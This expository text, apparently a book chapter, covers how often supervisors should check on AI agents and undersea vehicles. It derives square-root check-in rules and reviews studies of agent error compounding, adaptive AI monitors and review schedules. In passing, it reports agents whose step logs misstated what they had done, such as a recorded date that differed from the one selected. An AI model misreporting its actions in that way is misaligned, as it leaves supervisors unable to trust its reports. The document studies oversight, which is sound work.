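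A horizon measures human working time, not the agent's running time. If an agent works four times as fast as a skilled person, it finishes 27 minutes' worth of human work in under seven minutes, so a supervisor who waited 27 minutes to check in would leave it alone four times too long. The ratio varies from task to task, and an agent stuck in a loop can run for hours while doing almost nothing. A horizon is also based only on whether the finished task succeeded, so it doesn't show when in the run a failure began.

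### What happens after the first error

An agent's error can stay the same size or compound, depending on what the agent does with it. Wang and colleagues studied this in 95 failed runs from two public collections, most of them attempts by teams of AI agents to answer research questions. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, read each run in full, recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, and traced how that fault spread. Wang and colleagues sorted the results into seven categories, and a run can fall into several.

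| Dynamic | What happens | Failed runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated exposure | More steps give an error more chances to occur | 38 |
| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong result and uses it again | 74 |
| Drift | The work departs from a stated goal, plan or policy | 36 |
| Cascade | One error affects several later events | 23 |
| External impact | Going back to an earlier state leaves outside consequences in place | 0 |
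| Observability debt | Finding the cause needs information that is missing | 44 |
| Resource exhaustion | The run, or an attempt to recover, exceeds its budget | 18 |

Repeated exposure corresponds to the ordinary fault rate, while contamination and cascade can make an error compound. Drift in this narrower sense could follow any of the gradual shapes, since the count doesn't show how fast the work departed from its goal. The zero for external impact is weak evidence about agents in general, because the agents acted on a shared or outside system in only 3 of the 95 runs.

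In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the fault typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through. This only weakly supports Ord's falling fault rate, because the method selects the earliest fault that mattered, and because an agent that starts repeating itself lengthens the run, which makes the fault appear earlier as a percentage of the whole.

The counts are also a limited guide to agents that run for a day. Every run in the sample had failed, so the counts cannot measure how often errors occur or how often agents recover from them. Many runs were short, with a median of about ten steps in the larger group. Wang and colleagues report no systematic human check of Claude's annotations. Independent human labels for the decisive mistake were within one step of Claude's choice in 59 per cent of the 88 runs, although the labels and Claude's annotations marked slightly different things.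 In 11 runs Claude's choice came later than the human one, and Wang and colleagues checked those by hand.

Better evidence for compounding comes from experiments that compare an agent's work with and without an earlier mistake. In one, cited by Wang and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task, then inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier work. Accuracy on later steps fell. Because the researchers chose where to put the errors, the task's difficulty cannot explain the drop.

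Lee (2026) compared repeated runs by the same model on the same tool-using task. After one tool call departed from the standard route, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. This result measures drift from a reference path directly, and it suggests that one departure can lead to another. An older result for GPT-4 is consistent with this. Its code edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit. That evidence is weaker, because difficult code could have caused both the first failure and the later ones.

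Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending business for more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Every model had runs that went off course after it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into repetitive loops. According to Wang and colleagues, these breakdowns did not coincide with when the model ran out of room for earlier text. A larger memory would therefore not necessarily have prevented them.

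These findings are consistent with a fault rate that falls as a task continues. The falling rate is the chance of a first failure among runs that have not failed yet, whereas the experiments show that a run that already contains an error becomes more likely to produce others. A supervisor waiting for the next check-in does not know whether the run already contains an error.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the importance of recovery with a small model. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing permanently. If the agent never removes an error, only about 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps, and half of those contain an error. If it has a 25 per cent chance per step of finding and removing the error, about 60 per cent survive. The percentages are invented, but the model shows how an agent that makes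 mistakes fairly often can remain useful if it corrects them quickly.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Agents often made a new plan when they ran into trouble, but the plan kept the false assumption that had caused it. No agent completely removed the error in any of the failed runs.

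The time since the last check-in, t, is harder to use for AI agents than for vehicles. A satellite fix gives a vehicle's position regardless of earlier errors, so t restarts at zero. But a reviewer may approve an agent's latest output without finding a false assumption in its notes or plan. The error then continues to grow from the time it began, so a schedule that counts from the review will underestimate it.

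### How long an evaluation stays informative

Supervisors often choose a check-in interval from past tests, which can go out of date. The company may change the agent's instructions, the supplier may update the underlying model, or users may start asking for different things. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, estimated how quickly tests went out of date for an agent that conducts job interviews by video.

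Human reviewers scored 2,611 of the agent's interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using the same checklist throughout. Because a change of reviewer can look like a change in the agent, Zhang and Esposito compared the reviewers' scores on the same batches. One reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than another, which was more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 over the period. That improvement barely showed in the raw averages because the stricter reviewer joined partway through.

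They then used the random-wandering formula to estimate how uncertain the company would become about the agent's quality if it stopped testing. Apart from the company's recorded software releases, the agent's quality moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week. Uncertainty rises to 0.18 after four weeks, 0.25 after eight and 0.30 after twelve. After about five weeks it reaches 0.20, the size of the largest change they saw around a software release, and the company could no longer tell whether a change that large had occurred.

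The five-week figure is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 21 weeks. It also concerns the agent's average quality over many interviews, so it can help decide how often to repeat the tests behind a schedule, but not how long a single run can go unchecked.

Most of the movement that the release records could not explain happened in one jump in late May, rather than through random wandering. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for that jump, the remaining scores were consistent with no movement. A square-root curve describes such a jump badly, because the old test results stay accurate until it happens and are wrong immediately afterwards. The cause could have been an unrecorded change to the software, an update by the supplier or a different mix of candidates. Zhang and Esposito expect less unexplained movement where a company records every change and its supplier provides a fixed version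 of the model, and more where the model or the users keep changing.

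## Setting a regular interval

A supervisor who has estimated how fast the work goes wrong must still decide how often to check it. Errors continue for longer when checks are rare, but checking too often takes more effort than preventing the errors is worth. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, one of the two engineers who had proposed supervisory control, published a procedure for finding the best interval.

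### What a look is worth

In Sheridan's model, the supervisor of a changing process resets the controls at each observation to suit the latest information, then leaves them alone until the next one. The settings fit less and less well as the process changes. In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) summarizes the conclusion that there is a best interval between observations if the supervisor can extrapolate from an observation and each observation has a cost.

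How quickly an observation loses its value depends on the process. If a furnace's temperature hovers around an average, a supervisor can predict it easily just after checking it. Much later, the prediction is no better than the average, which the supervisor already knew. If the temporary improvement in prediction isn't worth the effort of a check, it is better not to check at all. A vehicle's navigation error usually has no upper limit and tends to keep growing until something corrects it, so there is nearly always some interval after which another check is worthwhile.

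*Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), a conference paper in NASA's archive, tested whether people find the best interval on their own. Subjects predicted a smoothed random signal without time pressure, choosing when to look at it and what value to set until the next look. Their score was the average squared gap between the signal and the setting, plus a time-averaged penalty for looking. They departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways, including a reluctance to choose a long interval even when it was optimal.

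Sheridan and Rouse also worked out the kind of signal and scoring penalties for which each person's choices would have been best. Someone who looks too often acts as if the penalty for looking were smaller, or the signal more erratic, than it is. In a laboratory this is a mistake, but a real operator may have good reason to fear a rare disaster that the experiment's scoring formula leaves out.

Moray reached a similar view in a wider review of the research. People tend to demand too much information and use what they have poorly, though with enough practice they can come surprisingly close to the optimum. Moray describes an experiment in which John Senders and colleagues had observers watch four meters that fluctuated at different speeds. At first the observers' eye movements varied widely, but after several hours they looked at each meter about as often as was optimal under sampling theory.

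A person who reviews an agent once a day makes only seven checks a week, far too few to learn the right interval from experience. It makes more sense to calculate the interval and schedule the checks in advance. Moray cites evidence that, at least in some tasks, people use fixed intervals more efficiently than irregular ones, and points out that judging when to check next is an extra task.

### The square-root rule

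A rough calculation of the interval T, in hours, requires only the cost c of one check-in, the fault rate λ, and the loss d for each hour that a fault goes undetected.

One check-in every T hours costs c/T per hour. A fault is about as likely to start early in an interval as late, so on average it runs for T/2 hours before the next check-in and costs dT/2. With λ faults an hour, the two costs together are:

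cost per hour = c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λd/2, to zero shows that the total is lowest when the two terms are equal. The best interval is therefore:

T* = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose an agent loses half an hour of work to each check-in, a fault occurs once every 400 hours, and all work done during a fault is wasted. Then c = 0.5, λ = 1/400 and d = 1, and the best interval is √(2 × 0.5 × 400), or 20 hours. The table gives the losses at that interval and at four others.

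| Interval | Hours lost to check-ins, per 100 | Hours lost to faults, per 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 10 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 hours | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 20 hours | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 40 hours | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 80 hours | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only 25 per cent, whereas quartering or quadrupling it more than doubles the total. Someone who checks in twice as often as necessary, a mild form of the habit that Sheridan and Rouse found, therefore loses little and is better protected if the fault rate turns out to be higher than expected.

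The Autosub trial had two major faults in 34 days, or about one every 408 hours, and its pilots heard from the vehicle roughly every 12 to 24 hours. That is close to the example, but the match proves little because the figure of half an hour per check-in is invented. At two hours per check-in, the best interval would be 40 hours. Strictly, the calculation should include only the compass failure, because λ should count faults that stay hidden until a check-in, and the false altitude readings brought the vehicle to the surface without one.

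Two faults were also compatible with true rates from one every five days to one every 140 days. The best interval varies less than the rate because it depends on the rate's square root. With c at half an hour, it runs from 11 hours at the highest rate to 58 hours at the lowest. If a supervisor chose 25 hours, the total loss would be less than 40 per cent above the minimum at any rate in that range.

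### What the rule assumes

The formula assumes that faults arrive independently at a constant rate and that they are rare within one interval. The second condition holds in the example, where the chance of a fault in 20 hours is about 5 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that a fault wastes as much work in its tenth hour as in its first, but the damage accelerates if later work builds on the error. Suppose a fault that has run for t hours wastes t²/10 hours of work. This is less than before if someone catches the fault within ten hours, and more if they catch it later. The best interval is then (3c/(2λk))^(1/3), with k = 0.1. This shortens it from 20 hours to about 14.

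The calculation can also include steady drift. If drift makes each hour's work worse by m for every hour since the last correction, the average loss from drift is mT/2 per hour, and the best interval becomes √(2c/(λd + m)).

A check-in usually takes longer after 40 hours of work than after ten, because there is more to review. If the reading time is proportional to the amount of work, it doesn't affect the best interval, since the total is the same however often the supervisor checks in. Only the fixed part of the time belongs in c, such as the time spent stopping the agent, reopening the files and remembering what the task was.

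A further assumption is that a check-in never makes things worse, but the Autosub pilots' recalibration shows that it can. If a correction introduces a new fault once in every hundred check-ins, c should also include the expected damage from that fault.

The rule minimises an average, so it doesn't limit the loss from a single fault. At an interval of 40 hours, the total in the example is only 25 per cent above the minimum, but one fault can waste nearly two days. A supervisor who can't accept that loss should first set an upper limit on the interval, then use the formula only to choose an interval below that limit.

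### The same rule for saving computer state

Computer engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its state in case the machine crashes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified derivation of Young's 1974 rule that the best time between saves is √(2 × mean time to failure × time to save). This is the check-in rule when c is the time to save, 1/λ is the mean time to failure, and d is 1.

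However, a crash destroys the work done since the last save, while a hidden fault spoils the work done between the fault and the next check-in. Both stretches average half an interval, which is why the formulas agree.

If nobody can tell when a fault began, the safe course is to return to the state saved at the last check-in and discard all work since, including any done before the fault. Each fault then wastes a whole interval of work instead of half of one on average, so the best interval becomes √(c/(λd)), or about 14 hours in the example. A log that lets reviewers find the start of a fault can therefore justify a longer interval.

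Later work refined Young's rule without changing it much. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) credits Daly with accounting for recovery time. Saxena and colleagues also include it in their version, which maximises the share of time the machine is available. With the figures from the example and a ten-hour recovery, their formula gives an interval of about 20.8 hours instead of 20. Recovery is slow, but it takes about the same time after each fault whatever the interval, so it has little effect on how often to check in.

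Saxena and colleagues find that Young's square-root rule holds when the computer detects an error in much less time than the interval between saves, but that if detection is very slow, the interval should be at least as long as the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), by contrast, finds that the rule remains a good approximation whatever the delay, provided errors are rare enough. The findings probably differ because of how many old saves the machine keeps. If each save overwrites the last, frequent saving can replace the only good copy with a corrupted one before anyone notices. A supervisor who keeps only the state approved at the latest review could lose the last good copy in the same way.

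*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) recommends the formula only as a guide for experimenting with different intervals, because real failure rates and save times vary. The same approach makes sense for check-ins. Since small departures from the best interval make little difference, a supervisor can start with the calculated value and adjust it based on what the first reviews find.

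### When a review misses the fault

So far, every check-in has found every fault. Suppose instead that a check-in finds an existing fault with probability q, and that each check-in is an independent attempt. The first check-in comes T/2 hours after the fault starts, on average. Finding the fault takes 1/q check-ins on average, so the fault survives another 1/q − 1 intervals after the first one. The mean detection delay is therefore:

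T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

This is T/2 at q = 1 and 1.5T, three times as long, at q = 0.5. The best interval becomes √(c/(λd(1/q − 1/2))), which is about 11.5 hours for q = 0.5.

| Chance that a check-in finds the fault | Best interval | Mean detection delay | Hours lost, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 hours | 10 hours | 5.0 |
| 90% | 18.1 hours | 11.1 hours | 5.5 |
| 75% | 15.5 hours | 12.9 hours | 6.5 |
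| 50% | 11.5 hours | 17.3 hours | 8.7 |
| 25% | 7.6 hours | 26.5 hours | 13.2 |

More frequent check-ins only partly make up for reviews that miss problems. If a review has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a problem, losses are 73 per cent higher than with perfect reviews, even under the best schedule.

Longer reviews may be a better use of the time. Suppose a one-hour review finds 90 per cent of faults and a half-hour review finds 50 per cent. With the longer review, the best interval would be about 26 hours, and the total loss would fall from 8.7 hours per hundred to 7.8. In this example, doubling the length of the review is worthwhile if it raises the chance of detection above 80 per cent.

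All of this holds only if the reviews are independent, and often they aren't. If a reviewer reads the same summary each time and the summary omits the fault, the tenth review will miss it just as the first did. The Autosub pilots could have read the report of a successful calibration every hour without learning that the compass was wrong.

Suppose half of all faults are obvious at the first check-in and the other half are invisible at every one. A reviewer still finds half of new faults on average, but more frequent check-ins now help only with the visible ones. The invisible faults do the same harm whatever the interval. The rate of faults that the schedule can affect therefore drops to one every 800 hours, and the best interval rises to 28 hours, compared with 11.5 when the misses were independent. A supervisor who knew only that reviews catch half of new faults could not tell which interval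 to use.

The record of past faults helps a little. If reviewers sometimes find a fault that earlier check-ins missed, some of the misses must be due to chance or to a change in what the reviewers looked at. But a fault that nobody finds leaves no record. A supervisor can learn more by occasionally examining the work in a different way, such as by opening the files instead of reading the agent's account of them.

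### What a surfacing costs

For an undersea vehicle, c includes at least time, energy, money and exposure to danger. The time covers the trip up and back as well as the minutes at the surface. A vehicle at a depth of 1,000 metres that climbs and dives at 0.2 metres per second takes about 2.8 hours to surface and return. If it also spends half an hour at the surface, c is 3.3 hours, and the best interval in the example rises from 20 hours to 51. A glider avoids most of this extra time because it climbs and dives continually anyway, which is one reason its pilots can hear from it every few hours.

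Pereira, Heidarsson and colleagues estimated in *A Communication Framework for Cost-effective Operation of AUVs in Coastal Regions* that satellite calls for a three-week glider mission off Southern California cost about 2,400 US dollars, roughly half of the expendable cost of the deployment. That is about 114 dollars a day, or 29 dollars a call if the glider surfaces every six hours. Another group reported about 180 dollars a day. These figures date from around 2009, so they illustrate the kind of cost rather than current prices.

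The satellite link carried at most 2,400 bits per second. Slow transfers kept the glider at the surface longer, which worried Pereira and colleagues because the area has heavy ship traffic. The slow link also meant that operators often had to send only part of the data.

The formula can include danger at the surface as an expected loss of time. If each surfacing carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a vehicle whose replacement is worth the equivalent of 5,000 hours of work, the expected loss is half an hour per surfacing. Adding that half hour to c in the original example doubles it and lengthens the best interval to 28 hours.

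Pereira and colleagues tried to make contact cheaper and shorten the time at the surface by using radio stations on shore. In their best field test, at a range of 3.5 km, the radio was six times as fast as the satellite link, and compressing the files about fourfold raised the effective gain to 24 times. At 9.2 km the rate was about a tenth as high. Cheaper contact also shortens the best interval, which halves if c falls to a quarter. The total loss halves as well, because faults run for less time before someone finds them.

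### Choosing check-ins for an AI agent's task

The square-root rule treats work as continuous, but an AI agent's task consists of separate steps, and a person can calculate the best points to check in. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate websites and other software on a user's behalf.

They began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, including grocery shopping, booking a hotel and playing a cooking game. Participants mostly saw the result only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. The most common fault was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. One agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

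Most people handled errors the same way. They checked whether the final screenshot matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent what to change and waited while it redid everything from that step onward.

Zhou and colleagues modeled the user's time in this cycle. Each step has its own probability of success, and one wrong step makes all later ones wrong until the user corrects it. When a check-in reveals an error, the user inspects the steps from the last verified one up to the first mistake, and the agent redoes the steps from the mistake up to the check-in. Wherever the mistake lies, a longer gap between check-ins adds to the time spent inspecting or redoing steps.

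The model finds the best schedule by dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions from last to first. The task always ends with a check-in, so the last step involves no choice. For the step before it, the program compares checking in immediately with carrying on to the end. At each earlier step, it compares every possible next check-in, using the results already calculated for the rest of the task. This avoids testing every combination of check-ins separately.

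The paper's worked example has five steps with success probabilities of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. An agent starting at step 1 should first check in after step 2, and one starting at step 3 can run to the end of step 5. If the user finds at the first check-in that step 2 was wrong, the agent restarts there and checks in again after step 3. Solving the paper's equation with these figures gives an expected 7.5 units of checking, diagnosis and rework, compared with 9.0 for checking in after every step and 9.7 for checking in only at the end.

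When all steps are equally reliable, the square-root rule gives schedules similar to those from Zhou and colleagues' program. One set of their simulations used a 16-step image-editing task in which it took ten seconds to confirm, three to inspect a step and ten to redo one. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the program scheduled a single check-in at the end. The square-root rule, with a loss of 13 seconds for each step of delay, gives an interval of about 12 steps. Since the task must end with a check-in, one final review takes slightly less time than two reviews eight steps apart. At 70 per cent reliability or below, the program put a check-in after nearly every step.

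Zhou and colleagues also simulated check-ins at random steps, with 5,000 runs for each schedule. Too few check-ins led to a lot of rework, and too many wasted time on confirmation. Their own schedule was only slightly better than the best random one, which had the same number of check-ins. The number of check-ins therefore matters more than their exact positions when steps are much alike. Unequal gaps help more when some steps are much riskier than others.

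Forty-eight participants from a university community tested the schedule. Each supervised a simulated agent on a shopping task, an image-editing task and the cooking game, once with the model's check-ins and once with a check-in only at the end. The model's check-ins reduced the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54 per cent). Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate check-ins, and seven preferred a single check at the end. Each confirmation also took 38 per cent less time because people had fewer steps to consider, although they spent more time on confirmations in total.

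The saving depended heavily on where the error was: about 29 per cent for early errors and 2 per cent for errors in the middle, while late errors made the schedule with intermediate check-ins 4.5 per cent slower. Every run compared contained an error. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and the extra check-ins would only waste time on those. This makes the measured saving look too high. But if each step is equally risky, the first error is more likely to come early than late, and the check-ins saved most on early errors. The overall saving in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.54 per cent.

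The tasks were also short, at 8 to 16 steps and a few minutes each, so nobody had to remember what a task was about after a night away from it. Zhou and colleagues simulated the agent so that its speed and mistakes would be the same for every participant. This made the comparison fair but removed much of what makes real agents hard to supervise. The model also counts only time, so sending an email to the wrong person counts as no worse than any other step that takes as long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory check-ins before high-stakes actions.

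The assumption most likely to fail in longer work is that a review reveals the error. Once a user approves a step, the model treats it and everything before it as correct. But participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study. If a reviewer had the same one-in-eight chance of missing a fault at each check-in, independently of earlier check-ins, the best interval in the earlier example would shorten only from 20 hours to about 18. However, the reasons for the misses make independence doubtful. In two hotel bookings, the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was unclear whether that counted as wrong. In three rounds of the cooking game, people saw that something was off but did not find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. A reviewer with the same expectations could easily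 miss the same errors on a second look.

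## Changing the interval during the work

The square-root rule gives one interval for a whole job because it assumes that the fault rate and the time a check-in takes are constant. Either can change. An agent may be more likely to go wrong in its first hour than in its thirtieth, and a reviewer may need longer to read a nearly finished report than an outline. With equal intervals, some check-ins then come when they do little good.

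### More reviews at the start

In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) argue that a person with a limited number of reviews should place them close together at first and further apart later. In their model, an agent builds something in stages, such as the paragraphs of a literature review. The person knows what each stage should contain, while the agent has only a general description and must guess the rest. At each review, the person gives feedback and the agent revises all its work so far before continuing.

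The best schedule minimises the sum of the error in the finished work and the effort of reviewing. The error is measured as the squared difference between each stage and what the person wanted. Luo and Ding assume that the agent's error depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review, and that it rises with that number. They also assume that a later review cuts the error in each stage to a fixed fraction, κ, that what the person wants from later stages does not depend on the agent's unreviewed drafts, and that a review takes more effort the later it comes.

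Under these assumptions, the best gap before each review is at least as long as the gap before the previous one. The result does not cover the gap after the last review, and Luo and Ding suggest holding that review at the very end.

The best gaps are unequal because the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time, so each review takes more effort than the last. Luo and Ding prove that if reviews took no effort, the best gaps would differ by at most one stage. With three reviews, delaying the first by one stage and keeping the later gaps the same delays all three, so the person reads an extra stage three times. Lengthening only the gap before the third review adds one stage of reading once, so long gaps add the least reading when they come near the end.

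Suppose a task has ten stages and three reviews, the error grows by one unit per stage, κ is 0.2, and reading a stage adds 0.4 units to the total cost. If the reviewer reads all the work so far at each review, reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9 give the lowest possible total, 11.0, while evenly spaced reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9 give 11.8. If the reviewer reads only the work added since the last review, both schedules require nine stages of reading, and the evenly spaced one has the lower total, 8.2 against 9.0.

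Whether the principle applies therefore depends on how much old work each review covers. An editor who has to reread a whole report to judge its newest chapter has good reason to start early, much more than a programmer who looks only at the lines changed since the last review.

Luo and Ding also suggest that early feedback quickly narrows the agent's options. This is plausible, but their proof doesn't depend on it, because they model feedback after stage 1 as no more informative than feedback after stage 8. Hamilton's analysis suggests that AI agents' fault rates fall as they work, which is a separate reason for early reviews. Under the square-root rule, if an agent is four times as likely to go wrong in its first few hours as it is later, the interval during those hours should be half as long.

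Following the model can also be dangerous. If the cost of review rises steeply enough, the model's schedule has every review at the start and none during the rest of the work. That may suit a draft whose author can accept some errors at the end, but not a task in which a late mistake could delete a database.

Luo and Ding used two kinds of task to test five schedules of three reviews each, plus a condition with no review. An agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts, and it built ten web pages. A second language model played the human reviewer, with access to the real section or the design brief. The same model also scored the results out of ten in a separate role.

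| Reviews after stages | Gaps before reviews | Related work: tokens read | Related work: score | Web pages: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
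| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 1, 1 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

Any schedule of reviews was better than none. For the related-work sections, the five schedules scored within 0.2 points of one another, about the size of the standard errors, so timing made no measurable difference to quality. The later schedules required more reading because the drafts were longer by then. For the web pages, the two schedules that bunched all their reviews together scored lowest. The schedule with nearly equal gaps of 2, 3 and 3 did about as well as the best schedule and better than the one with steeply growing gaps of 1, 3 and 5.

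Luo and Ding conclude that the results agree with their principle, but the results are a weak test because four of the five schedules satisfy the principle, including the nearly equal one. The only schedule with shrinking gaps also leaves the agent alone for the first seven stages, and that delay could explain its poor score on the web pages. The experiments support spreading reviews through the work, and starting early if each review means rereading everything. They do not show that growing gaps produce better work than equal ones.

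### A trial leg before a long commitment

Operators of undersea vehicles also have reason to check early, because a vehicle in trouble under ice cannot surface and call for help. Marine Technology News' *AUVs Under Ice* reports that Autosub2 disappeared about 14 km in from the ice edge. The loss prompted engineers in Southampton and much of the wider field to study how the risk of losing a vehicle grows with distance.

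*Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) applies the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. For each distance at which a failure occurred, the method calculates the share of missions still running that got past that point, then multiplies the shares together. A mission that ended safely at 20 km counts only up to that distance.

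Losses alone are too rare for this to work, so the analysts also used the vehicle's record of faults. They asked experts how likely each fault would be to cause a loss in a particular setting, such as open water or under an ice shelf, and counted the fault as that fraction of a loss. If ten missions reached 5 km and one had a fault there with a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss under ice, the estimated chance of survival falls by 2 per cent at that point. Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss during their missions*, went on to update the risk as a vehicle covers more distance.

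The shape of a survival curve shows whether a short trial leg is worthwhile. Suppose a vehicle has a 4 per cent chance of a fatal fault in its first 10 km, because of a loose connector or a wrong setting, and a 0.05 per cent chance for each kilometre after that. If it travels 100 km under the ice without a trial, it has about an 8 per cent chance of being unable to return. If it first completes 10 km in open water, where operators can recover it, the risk over the same 100 km under the ice falls to about 5 per cent. With a constant fault rate, the trial would not reduce the risk of the long leg.

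The Autosub team's short opening legs partly fit this practice. An operator could do the same with an AI agent by letting it work for an hour, then reading everything it has done before leaving it to run overnight. A trial covers only the set-up tested, so anyone who later changes the agent's model, tools or instructions needs another short run, as the Autosub pilots learned from their experience with the compass.

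### Shorter gaps after bad signs

A schedule fixed in advance does not change in response to what the reviews find. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied the value of such changes using software agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. A second AI model supervised the agent by reading its recent steps and giving it advice.

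The agent first worked without a monitor, solving 145 tasks and failing 155. It then attempted all 300 again with a check every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Of the 155 tasks it had failed alone, it solved 37 (23.87 per cent) with a check every 3 steps and 22 (14.19 per cent) with a check every 15. On the tasks it had already solved, its success rate was at least 88.28 per cent at every interval. Frequent checks therefore mattered mostly on the tasks the agent had failed alone, and they also used more tokens.

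Some of the 155 failed tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt without any monitor. Of the 145 previously solved tasks, 17 failed at the interval where this group did worst. Bad advice may have caused some of those failures, but outcomes clearly vary between runs. The 22 successes with a check every 15 steps could therefore be largely luck. Luck should affect all intervals equally, though, so it cannot easily explain the extra 15 successes with a check every 3 steps.

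A supervisor doesn't know in advance which runs will fail, so it has to look for signs of trouble during the work. Cadence, a monitor that Wang, Ye and colleagues built, uses the result of each check to set the gap before the next one. The first check comes after 5 steps. If the agent is on track or has made only minor slips, the monitor offers advice and makes the next gap two steps longer than the last, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed step, has the agent try again, and returns to a gap of 5. In a run with no serious trouble, the first four checks come at steps 5, 12, 21 and 32. If the check at step 32 finds a serious problem, the next comes at step 37.

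With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, this raised the success rate from 17 per cent without a monitor to 42.33 per cent. The best fixed schedule in the main comparison reached 34 per cent, but its monitor could only give advice, not discard a step. A fairer comparison gives every schedule the same powers:

| Gap between checks | Tasks solved | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 steps | 45.67% | 12.45 |
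| Always 5 steps | 42.00% | 8.03 |
| Always 7 steps | 33.33% | 5.07 |
| Adaptive, starting at 5 | 42.33% | 5.90 |

Agents on the adaptive schedule solved about as many tasks as agents checked every 5 steps, with 27 per cent fewer checks. Agents checked every 3 steps solved slightly more, but the difference from the adaptive schedule was not statistically significant. Getting about the same result with fewer checks would help a human supervisor who has little time.

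The size of that gain depends on the settings. The adaptive schedule in the table was the best of five versions that Wang, Ye and colleagues tried. When the gap grew by four steps instead of two after each good check, the success rate fell to 37 per cent with 5.5 checks per task, not far above the rate for the fixed gap of 7. The monitor also helped less with a better agent. With GPT-5-mini, Cadence raised the success rate only from 48.33 to 53 per cent.

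Lee's finding that one departure from the standard route makes another more likely also supports shortening the interval. If finding a fault means that the fault rate is probably four times what the supervisor had assumed, the square-root rule halves the interval.

Lengthening the gap after a good review is riskier, because the review may have missed something. Wang, Ye and colleagues analysed 284 failed runs and attributed 141 of the failures to a monitor that misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor guidance. A monitor that overlooks a serious fault will judge the run healthy and wait longer before looking again. The Autosub pilots did much the same after their second calibration. An adaptive schedule therefore needs a firm upper limit on the gap, and a supervisor should extend the gap only after a check that would have exposed a fault.

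### Contact when something happens

A supervisor can have the agent make contact when its error reaches a limit, instead of changing the schedule at each review. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated how much this can help in a simple case where a quantity wanders at random and each contact resets it to zero.

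Let x be the error, in units chosen so that the average of x² grows by one every hour. With a contact every T hours, the average squared error over an interval is:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ t dt = T/2

Now suppose contact happens only when the error reaches a threshold d in either direction. The average of x² still grows by one every hour, and x² equals d² at each contact, so the average time between contacts is d² hours. Setting d² = T gives the same number of contacts as the fixed schedule.

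Over a long run, the share of time that the error spends at each value is greatest at zero and falls in a straight line to nothing at d and −d. The density is therefore (d − |x|)/d², and the average squared error is:

2 ∫₀ᵈ x²(d − x)/d² dx = d²/6 = T/6

This is one third of the error under the fixed schedule. A trigger prompts contact only when the error is large, whereas a fixed schedule sometimes prompts contact when the error is small and leaves large errors until the next scheduled contact.

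For a vehicle whose random wandering reaches 25 metres after one hour, daily contact gives a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 87 metres. A trigger with the same average number of contacts reduces the typical error to 50 metres, and the error never exceeds 122 metres. The operators could instead set the trigger to keep the typical error at 87 metres and hear from the vehicle only every three days on average.

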